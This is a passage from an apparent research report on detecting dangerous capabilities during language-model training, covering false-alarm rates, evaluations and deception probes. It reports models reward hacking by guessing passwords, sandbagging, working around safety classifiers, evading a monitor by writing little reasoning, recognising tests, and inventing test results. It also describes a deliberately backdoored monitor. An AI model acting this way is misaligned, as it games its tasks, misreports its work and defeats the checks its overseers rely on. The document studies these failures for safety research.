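If A's value is higher than B's by 1, for instance, the network chooses A about 73% of the time. The researchers could also predict the 24 values from the order of training, including for held-out sequences.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to forecast, before fine-tuning starts, how a dataset will change the model's tendencies. This forecast would come earlier than any signal measured during the run. But researchers have to assume which motives are worth modelling, much as they have to assume a persona when they build a persona monitor, and the method's proposers have not yet shown that it works on language models.

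## Handling false alarms and harmless transitions

Language models can learn grammar, copying and arithmetic through rapid changes in structure. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so a transition that produces a dangerous ability may look just like one that improves punctuation. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders wrote that the strongest critique they knew of was that nobody yet knew how common transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. If transitions are common, most of a detector's alarms will be about harmless ones.

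Sudden improvements do seem to be common. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that they happen throughout training but don't show in the average loss, because many S-shaped curves with different timings add up to a smooth one. They split each change in loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss separated only the digit positions, while grouping by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

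This method doesn't give a reliable count of transitions. It dates a breakthrough to the step where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a step, even one that changes almost steadily. The count also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. For example, in the experiment on suppressing grammatical attention in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), the ordinary model seemed to get better at using short and long contexts at once, while the suppressed one improved in separate stages. But the ordinary model's checkpoints were further apart at that point, so it may have had separate stages too.

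### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a training run contains 200 detectable transitions, one of which is dangerous. A detector flags 90% of dangerous transitions and 5% of harmless ones. (These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a frontier model.) On average, the detector raises 0.9 true alarms and 0.05 × 199, or about 10, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is right is therefore

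0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 8%.

The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of danger from 0.5% to 8%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 9.95 | 8% |
| Detector flags every dangerous transition | 1 | 9.95 | 9% |
| Detector flags half of dangerous transitions | 0.5 | 9.95 | 5% |
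| Detector flags 1% of harmless transitions | 0.9 | 1.99 | 31% |
| Detector flags 0.1% of harmless transitions | 0.9 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Five of the 200 transitions are dangerous | 4.5 | 9.75 | 32% |
| One of 2,000 transitions is dangerous | 0.9 | 99.95 | 0.9% |
| Only one run in ten has a dangerous transition | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more likely to be right, while catching more of the dangerous transitions barely helps. For alarms to be right half the time, the detector could flag only about 0.45% of harmless transitions. A more sensitive detector could even make alarms less reliable if most of the extra transitions it finds are small and harmless.

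Computer security has the same problem, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detectors need a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher writes that none of the data-mining detectors popular at the time had a false-alarm rate low enough to be viable, and that people still don't clearly understand how low it has to be.

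Researchers have measured how often hospital alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, are false. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed one widely used alarm through 227,091 hospital visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, depending on the hospital system. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and sepsis followed within four hours of only 2–4% of the high scores, so staff would have had to check 24 to 69 of them to find one true case.

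*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model looks more accurate when scored by patient than by prediction. For patients who developed sepsis, the usual patient-level method takes the highest score from the last few hours before it began, so it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. In their data, 14.5% of alarms were right when scored by patient and 4% when scored by prediction. Scoring only the last alarm before a capability appears in a neural network also ignores earlier false alarms.

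False-alarm rates per run and per transition also differ greatly. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of flagging each of 199 harmless transitions in a run, it would raise at least one false alarm in almost every such run. Howe counted by run, and the combined alarm for induction did not fire in any of the 33 blocked runs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with false alarms in up to 9% of such runs. When runs are split into fitting and test sets, Howe requires at least five negative runs in each, but five runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

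### Where false alarms come from

Each of the main sources of false alarms leaves a different pattern in the logs.

| Source | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A change of learning rate, batch size or data mix | The signal moves when the settings change, often in many components at once | Continue a copy of the run with the old settings |
| Sampling noise | The jump disappears in a repeat estimate | Sample the same checkpoint again with new chains and a different step size |
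| Testing many components at many checkpoints | Isolated alarms appear in unrelated places | Measure the flagged component again on fresh data |
| A precursor that forms for another purpose | The precursor appears but the capability doesn't follow | Train models that need the precursor but can't develop the capability |
| A signal that detects an intervention | Alarms follow the intervention whether or not the capability appears | Apply the intervention to runs where the capability can't form |

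Changes in learning rate are hard to avoid, because many developers keep the rate constant for most of training and lower it towards the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss then starts falling much faster. One explanation compares the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the parameters move downstream but stay some way up the valley's sides. Lowering the rate lets them drop to the bottom, so the loss now reflects progress they had already made downstream. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that curvature also rises during this phase across architectures, so an alarm based on the Fisher trace could go off without any new structure.

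Some of these effects are temporary. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers halved or doubled the learning rate partway through training two small models, and the effective curvature tended to return towards its earlier value. A lasting change is therefore better evidence of new structure than a temporary one. But this test doesn't help when the learning rate keeps falling until training ends.

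Changing the data mix can produce a false alarm even if the parameters stay the same, because the LLC and susceptibilities depend on the data used to calculate the loss. If a developer adds more code to the training data and the monitor switches to the new mix, its estimates may jump. Measuring every checkpoint on the same reference data avoids this. Gradient size, which is calculated from the training batches themselves, jumped each time Rao and colleagues switched datasets in their fine-tuning cycles.

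Repeating an estimate exposes random noise but not a consistent error in the sampler. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports trying many step sizes and choosing one from a range over which the LLC estimate stayed level, which is a useful precaution. A jump that persists across such a range is more believable. Running longer chains may help less than expected because successive draws resemble each other. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* advises judging a chain by its effective number of independent draws, not its length.

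Testing every component at every checkpoint produces false alarms even if each measurement is fairly reliable. Pythia-1B would need 22,176 tests, and if noise sets off 1% of them, there will be about 222 false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that risk below 5%, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 440,000. If the noise is normally distributed, the threshold would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average, and the monitor would miss many small changes.

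*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper argues that this correction isn't enough for neural networks, where several structures can each produce the same behaviour on their own. An explanation can then look valid without describing the computation the network uses. So an alarm that remains after correction could still lead an investigator to the wrong mechanism.

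The last two sources in the table come from Howe's experiments, in which previous-token heads formed without induction and a promising signal actually detected interventions. Howe also identifies some apparent false alarms that may be correct, because they come from runs that would have gained the capability with more training. A developer should take such an alarm seriously, since someone might later train the model further.

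### Why alarms miss things

A transition detector can miss a capability that grows gradually. If a component's influence grows by 1% from each checkpoint to the next, it more than quadruples over 150 checkpoints without any noticeable jump. Comparing each checkpoint with much earlier ones would reveal the growth, but would also flag all the harmless abilities that improve slowly.

Warning signals in ecology have a similar limitation. Most of them detect a system's increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances, which happens when gradual pressure erodes its stability. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists at least three other ways an ecosystem can tip. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined 18 records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes and classified the shifts in only four as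 the kind these signals can detect. Even suitable signals miss some shifts when records are short, noisy or infrequently sampled.

Models can also lose capabilities. Howe found that the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. An evaluator who tested only the final model might wrongly count an earlier alarm as false. If a model lost something protective, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, the loss would be dangerous. A monitor therefore has to track falls as well as rises, which gives it more chances to raise false alarms. And if a model becomes malicious by reusing an old structure, as in the persona experiments, there may be no new transition to detect.

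### What other fields have learned about scoring warnings

Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, applied the ecologists' signals to 9,401 students who used a mathematics website and found warnings in 88.2% of them. However, they selected only students who dropped out, so the study can't give a false-alarm rate, and the signals might be just as common among students who stayed. Two of their six indicators are also the same measurement, since one is defined as 1 minus the other.

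The team looked more closely at 1,021 cases in which warnings appeared only in the first half of a student's record. Average scores afterwards rose in 58.9% of these cases and fell in 41.1%, and only 29.2% of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers interpret the warnings as signs of instability that don't indicate whether a student's scores will rise or fall. Yang's clustering signal had a similar limitation in image networks, where it gave the same early warning before a good outcome and a bad one.

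Selecting cases by their outcome can also create a signal where none exists. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse, but some collapsed by chance. Among 266 of these collapses, two standard warning signals rose beforehand more often than they did in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must first go through a run of losses, and that run looks like a trend. Researchers risk the same error when they start with a model known to have a capability and search its old checkpoints for warnings. They can avoid it by training many models from the same starting conditions and scoring all of them.

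The share of warnings that are correct also needs to be compared with the base rate. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* compares it with the share of patients who had a transition at all. In the lake study, one machine-learning detector flagged 92% of transitions in monthly data, but also 80% of the series without one. The study had 44 series with a transition and 242 without, so about 17% of the detector's alarms would be correct, only slightly more than the 15% of all series that had a transition. After the researchers rescaled its inputs, the detector flagged only 12% of transitions and 23% of the other series, which is worse than guessing.

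### Choosing a threshold

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more dangerous changes and causes more false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured this trade-off for two methods. One looks for rising variance, and the other compares how well a stable model and a deteriorating model fit the data. They fitted both models to three datasets, then simulated 500 records from each model to count the errors.

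| Dataset | Variance: crashes caught at 5% false alarms | Model comparison: crashes caught at 5% false alarms | Variance: false alarms when catching 90% | Model comparison: false alarms when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ancient glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

On the last two datasets, variance was barely better than chance. The model comparison usually did much better, but this was a best case, because the test records came from the same models that the method fits. Boettiger and Hastings also warn against automatically adopting the conventional 5% limit on false positives, since using it implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed catastrophe.

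The best threshold depends on the harm from missing a dangerous transition and the burden of responding to a false alarm. In the example with 200 transitions, there are about 11 false alarms for every true one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a dangerous transition outweighs the burden of 11 needless responses. If the response is two days of extra testing while training continues, the 11 or so alarms in a run take about 22 days of evaluators' time. If the response is to stop training for two days, they delay training by about 22 days. A developer could reasonably accept the extra testing but not the delay.

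The developer can therefore set a low threshold for taking a closer look and require more evidence before stopping the run. If a second test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, 62% of the alarms that passed both would be correct, but the two tests together would catch only 81% of dangerous transitions. The errors might not be independent, since one change of learning rate could set off both tests. Requiring two signals can also discard too many correct warnings. In the bipolar study, the two indicators overlapped by only 7% for transitions to depression.

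Developers already distinguish between minor and serious loss spikes. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a training run that automatically returned to an earlier checkpoint only when a spike was wide, because narrow spikes often resolve without intervention and every restart uses compute. A structural alarm could similarly stop training only if the signal persisted over several checkpoints, but waiting for them uses up some of the lead time.

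A threshold that works in one setting may not work in another. Wong and colleagues found that hospital systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases, even though each had tuned the software to its own patients.

Silencing repeated alarms also reduces the burden, but it can hide important ones. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the sepsis alarm for eight hours after each alert, its ability to rank risky moments above safe ones fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They think early false alarms silenced later true ones in the same patients. A training monitor that ignored a component for a while after a false alarm could fail in the same way.

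## Comparing with evaluations and probes on the same checkpoints

Developers can also look for danger by testing each checkpoint directly. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as finding security flaws, and alignment tests measure what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. Developers can run probes on the model's activations or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. These methods are much stronger alternatives to the local learning coefficient (LLC) than the loss curve is, and AI companies already use them.

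### What developers check during training

AI companies describe these checks in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes evaluations run throughout training to track how dangerous capabilities developed. Anthropic tested several checkpoints with safety training and several "helpful-only" ones without it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of another check, in which Anthropic reviewed 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Some of the transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints.

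According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. It checked the model's internals, using sparse autoencoder latents, for signs of deception, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* describes a final check before Anthropic's staff could use the model as a coding agent. Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about 12 quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests.

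Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic tested alignment continuously during post-training. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Anthropic sampled attempts from every step of reinforcement learning and had another model search them for cheating. In one large family of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1's cheating rates stayed roughly stable throughout.

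This monitoring also found a problem that Anthropic had missed when testing the tasks beforehand. Fairly early in the run, staff reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but didn't give the model a password, so training was rewarding it for guessing common ones. When Anthropic built a separate test with login screens, Mythos 5.1 tried to get past them every time, and in about 20% of attempts it did something more serious than guessing. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic removed those environments from future runs.

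This is roughly what the modest version of the 2023 proposal was meant to achieve, but Anthropic did it by reading the model's behaviour and didn't have to name password guessing as a target first. The warning wasn't early, though, because the model was already misbehaving when staff noticed, and all of Anthropic's released models turned out to do the same on the new test.

Tests that depend on outside experts are less frequent. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better training metrics could identify concerning models before developers pay for expensive assessments, and a developmental signal could be one such metric.

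Developers also acknowledge that their tests might miss a sudden change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects some future model to bring a step change in biology and is not convinced that Anthropic's tests would catch it in advance.

### How much a clean result rules out

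One bad answer is enough to show that a model can misbehave, but any number of good answers only limits how often it does. If a model misbehaves at rate p and its answers are independent, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is roughly p = 3/n. When Rao and colleagues measured misalignment during fine-tuning, they sampled 400 answers at a time. A model that gave no misaligned answers in such a sample could still give them about 0.75% of the time.

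| Answers, all of them good | Highest compatible rate | Bad answers per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Real misbehaviour can be this rare. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, and found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A 400-answer test has only about a 4% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of answers. Anthropic considers this an inherent limit of behavioural testing, since no feasible number of tests would be enough to catch some behaviours.

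The limit also delays the warning. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour doubles every 1,000 training steps. A test with 30,000 answers has a 95% chance of showing at least one bad answer once the rate reaches 0.01%. A test with 400 answers doesn't have the same chance until the rate reaches 0.75%, about 6,200 steps later. A developer can therefore get an earlier warning from a larger test, but in this case it takes 75 times as many answers.

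The formula holds only if the grader recognises every bad answer. If it misses half of them, the limit for 400 answers doubles to about 1.5%. The test also has to include the circumstances in which the model misbehaves. Rao's 400 answers came from only eight questions, so finding no bad answers among them would be weak evidence about how the model answers other questions.

A model could exploit the sampling limit by misbehaving too rarely for a test to catch. To measure this ability, Anthropic told models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled 4,000 answers in each of five settings. Mythos 5.1 took the action only when the prompt supplied random characters or a procedure for generating them. It never took the action in the other three settings, so its rate there was probably below 0.075%. For now, the model seems unable to use this strategy without such help.

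### Finding abilities that prompting misses

A capability test can also miss an ability that the checkpoint already has. A model from the middle of pre-training has been trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it may fail a task by producing text that doesn't attempt it. Developers therefore try to elicit the ability by giving the model whatever help might bring it out.

An evaluation can detect a weak ability much sooner if it allows several attempts at each task. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' tests, records a score for hacking challenges that counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on each attempt would solve such a task about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²).

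In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a task begin to succeed at it at a lower level of general capability than models that only see examples in the prompt. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolating from the results, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. Their method uses only the models' behaviour and requires no knowledge of the circuit.

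Fine-tuning might teach the ability instead of revealing it, so developers should use few examples and fine-tune a much weaker model on the same ones as a control. They also need a separate fine-tuning run for each capability at each checkpoint. At least one developer in the institute's comparison tested a helpful-only model but did not mention fine-tuning it for particular tasks.

Fine-tuning is much less useful for measuring dispositions than for measuring capabilities. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) notes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that fine-tuning on correct answers reduces sandbagging in capability tests, but the team doesn't know whether anything similar exists for alignment tests. Training a model to answer chemistry questions correctly helps show what it knows, but training it to answer honestly changes the tendency that the developer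 wanted to measure.

### When the model recognises the test

Alignment tests work best if the model behaves as it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that offers a tempting shortcut and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task and peralice calls it tentative, but the difference between the two successive models is large.

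If a similar change happened within a training run, an alignment test could show steady improvement when the model was only getting better at recognising the test. Anthropic has found internal signs that models do recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge connected the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

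Test recognition doesn't always make models look better. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal representations largely separated tests from real use. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

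A model's written reasoning can show whether it has recognised a test and can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that reviewers miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that penalising what a model writes can teach it to leave things out. In one benchmark, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. Reading the reasoning helped the monitor, but Mythos 5.1 wrote very little of it in these attempts, even at the highest effort setting.

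The monitor may also be unreliable. FAR.AI trained a model that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved those in which it had helped with bioweapons, even though nothing in the transcripts identified which model had written them. The researchers built this flaw deliberately, so the result shows that such a flaw is possible but not how common it is. It is still a reason for caution when a developer uses one of its own models to review another.

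### Probes for deception

A probe avoids some of these problems because it reads the model's activations directly. The simplest kind calculates a score

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations and the weights w and b come from labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. FAR.AI's team argue that strategic deception probably requires the model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. If so, a probe could find that representation even when the answer is convincing. A weighted sum is also too simple to collude with the model it is monitoring.

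Probes have worked well in some tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their test sets. They still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response caught.

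The harder problem is detecting deception that differs from the probe's training examples. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested several detectors on different kinds of lie and found that they systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, which are the ones a developer would most want a probe to catch. FAR.AI's team say that researchers have not sufficiently explored generalisation to new kinds of deception, and that it may be harder for a small probe than for a language model with broad knowledge of the world.

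It is also unclear what a deception probe detects. Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors* raises the question of whether a model playing a liar intends to deceive. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists related open problems, including whether researchers can separate the intention to deceive from whether a statement is true, and how well lie detectors carry over from weaker models to more capable ones.

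A developer who wants to follow deception through training also needs the probe to work at different checkpoints. If the direction that represents deception at a checkpoint is at an angle θ to the probe's direction, the signal is multiplied by cos θ, so it halves at 60 degrees and disappears at 90. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia turned sharply early in pre-training. A probe fitted to the finished model would therefore give weak readings at early checkpoints and stronger ones later, as the feature turned towards the probe's direction. The developer might think that the model was becoming more deceptive when only the direction representing deception had changed.

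Refitting the probe at every checkpoint avoids this, as long as the labelled examples stay the same. Refitting may not be necessary during a short fine-tuning run. Nghiem and colleagues defined their trait directions before fine-tuning and still measured misalignment accurately at later checkpoints, and the toxic-persona latent in GPT-4o came from an autoencoder trained on the base model. FAR.AI's team thinks it is difficult for models to learn entirely new representations during post-training, which would help a probe keep working. This evidence doesn't show that a deception probe would work across pre-training.

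### What a developmental signal could add

The table compares these methods with the LLC and susceptibilities.

| Method | What developers need first | Main cost at each checkpoint | Lead over the behaviour | If the model recognises a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A named capability and suitable tasks | Running the tasks; sometimes fine-tuning or experts | None by default; fine-tuning can reveal an ability sooner | It may underperform |
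| Alignment tests | Situations that invite misbehaviour | Hundreds or thousands of answers, plus grading | None, but larger tests detect rarer misbehaviour | Results can shift in either direction |
| Review of written reasoning | Only a general idea of what would be worrying | Reading transcripts | A plan can appear before the action | It may leave out the important part |
| Probes | Labelled examples of the target | Running the model once over a set of texts | Almost none in tests on fine-tuned models | They can still work if the representation remains |
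| LLC and susceptibilities | Reference data and sampler settings, but no named target | Hundreds of training steps' worth of compute, or more | Unknown for dangerous behaviour | There is no test to recognise |

An LLC estimate can take far more computation than a test of the model's behavior, or about the same, depending on the test. Suppose the estimate takes 800 draws, each using 16 passages of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 12.8 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so the estimate is equivalent to reading about 38 million tokens. A chat test with 400 answers of 500 tokens processes 200,000 tokens, which takes about 1/190 of the computation. But an agent can produce 100,000 tokens in a single long task, so a test with 400 such tasks would process 40 million tokens, about the same as the LLC estimate. Measuring susceptibilities in every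 component would take far more computation than any of these.

The best argument for developmental signals is that they don't require anyone to name the danger in advance or the model to reveal it in its behaviour. Every capability test, alignment test and probe requires someone to choose which dangers to look for. Barez and colleagues write that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. An LLC estimate doesn't require the model to answer questions or perform tasks, so dishonest answers can't distort it.

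Both advantages are smaller than they seem. A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty either, and staff found the password guessing by reading transcripts without a named target. Anthropic also uses a tool that describes a model's activations in words, so researchers aren't restricted to a fixed list of concepts. An early checkpoint of Mythos 5.1 claimed that one version of a game's computer opponent had won decisively in its test runs, but it had not run any tests. According to the tool's description of its activations, it was inventing the experiment. That description is more specific than anything researchers have learned about a disposition from an LLC estimate.

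The LLC may also miss hidden behaviour because, like susceptibilities, it depends on the texts that researchers choose. Suppose a circuit affects the model's output only when there is evidence that nobody is monitoring the model. If the reference data contain no such evidence, changing the circuit won't affect the loss, so the circuit adds nothing to the LLC estimate. This can happen even if the model hasn't recognised that it is being tested.

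Several studies have compared some of these methods on the same checkpoints. Ji and colleagues studied bracket matching and Howe studied copying, both harmless abilities. Nghiem and colleagues studied misalignment but did not measure the LLC or susceptibilities. None of the studies tested whether the LLC or susceptibilities would warn of a dangerous capability earlier or more reliably than fine-tuning the same checkpoint and testing it.

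## Moving from small models to frontier training

Most of the evidence for developmental measurements comes from models with a few million parameters, while frontier models can have hundreds of billions. Researchers have since applied the local learning coefficient (LLC) and susceptibilities to models with several billion parameters, but to study compression and stylistic bias rather than to watch for dangerous capabilities.

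### Models with billions of parameters

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC at a series of checkpoints for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether it predicts how much someone can compress a model. They rounded the parameters to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. In theory, the number of bits needed for each parameter is roughly

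b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

where λ is the LLC, d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted rise in loss. Checkpoints with a higher LLC did need finer rounding. Over a selected range of checkpoints, the relationship was almost a straight line (R² of at least 0.98).

This is useful evidence, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But the LLC and the fineness of rounding both rise during training, so they would correlate somewhat even if they were otherwise unrelated. The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. With an LLC of 500, the formula gives the largest model about 0.00000007 bits per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. The project's safety question was how small a thief could make a stolen model, and the team did not look for dangerous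 capabilities.

The largest application of susceptibilities is to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, so any bias in it can spread to the model being trained. Many reward models give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measured how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training examples would change the reward model's loss on a benchmark for this bias. They then used these measurements to calculate example weights that should reduce the bias, and retrained the model with them.

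Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the better answer was the plainer one. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer was longer or more formatted, which the team partly intended. As a side effect, accuracy on this second kind of comparison fell by 44 percentage points for safety-related requests that a model should answer. The team traced most of that drop to a small class of training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation.

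This is probably the most safety-relevant result at this scale, since reward models shape how other models behave. However, the team already knew about the bias, the benchmark revealed the side effect, and the measurements were of a finished model. The result therefore shows that susceptibilities can help correct a known fault, but not that they can warn of an unknown one.

### Obstacles that money could reduce

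The compute needed for a whole-model LLC estimate is mainly an engineering problem and looks manageable. For the largest Pythia model, Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor. They used 400 draws, each with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 26 million tokens in all. Pythia's training batches contain 2.1 million tokens, so the estimate took about as much compute as 12 or 13 of the model's 143,000 training steps. Repeating it every 1,000 steps would add little more than 1% to the training compute. In the small transformers, an estimate took as much compute as hundreds of training steps because the training batches were much smaller.

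Measuring every component takes far more compute. The same model has 1,024 attention heads, and at this rate a separate estimate for each would take about 9% of the training compute at every checkpoint. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated LLC estimates for individual heads only on toy models. More compute won't help if the sampler is inaccurate. In Pythia-1B, the usual sampler settings moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed.

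Access is another obstacle, because outside researchers need checkpoints from frontier runs and developers rarely share them. The founders of Resolution expect that AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that have not invested heavily in security. They give this as one reason for building a large organisation.

Frontier developers usually train one model with each recipe, so they can't check whether a signal recurs across random seeds. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative called a forked run, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times and change a single factor, such as the order of the data. A fork that starts 90% of the way through takes only a tenth of the compute of a full run. But all the forks share the structure that formed before they split, so researchers can't use them to check whether an early transition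 would happen again. Frankle and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, found that forks from early checkpoints could end in different regions of the loss landscape, while later forks tended to end in the same one. The survey also reports that models acquire representations at largely consistent times across seeds, which makes the lack of repeats less serious.

Negative runs, in which the capability can't develop, are possible in models with several billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, Kyle O'Brien's team trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data differently for each. The filtering removed knowledge that the team used as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Comparing such models with unfiltered ones could show whether an alarm responds to the dangerous knowledge or to learning biology in general.

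The same approach would be difficult for deceptiveness, whatever the budget. Novels, history books and news reports describe people deceiving each other. A model trained without any of them would differ from an ordinary model in so many ways that it would be a poor control.

### Obstacles that more compute would not remove

A threshold learned from small models may not apply to large ones. Urdshals and colleagues reduced the sampler's step size from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.000003 for the largest, and focus on comparisons within a single model. A developer could define an alarm relative to earlier values in the same run, but would still have to decide how large a change should trigger it.

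Changes to the training recipe during a run make early warning harder. Howe's forecasts of induction would have failed when the learning rate changed, even though the circuit was the same. Training can also become unstable without any planned change. Urdshals and colleagues excluded checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original Pythia runs seemed unstable there. The smallest model's LLC estimate was already very large at step 90,000, which they attribute to the instability, so an alarm based on the LLC would probably have gone off.

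For most capabilities of concern, nobody knows a precursor to monitor. More compute would let researchers measure more components, but it wouldn't show which changes matter. Even a known component can change function. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into heads that help a model work out a task from examples.

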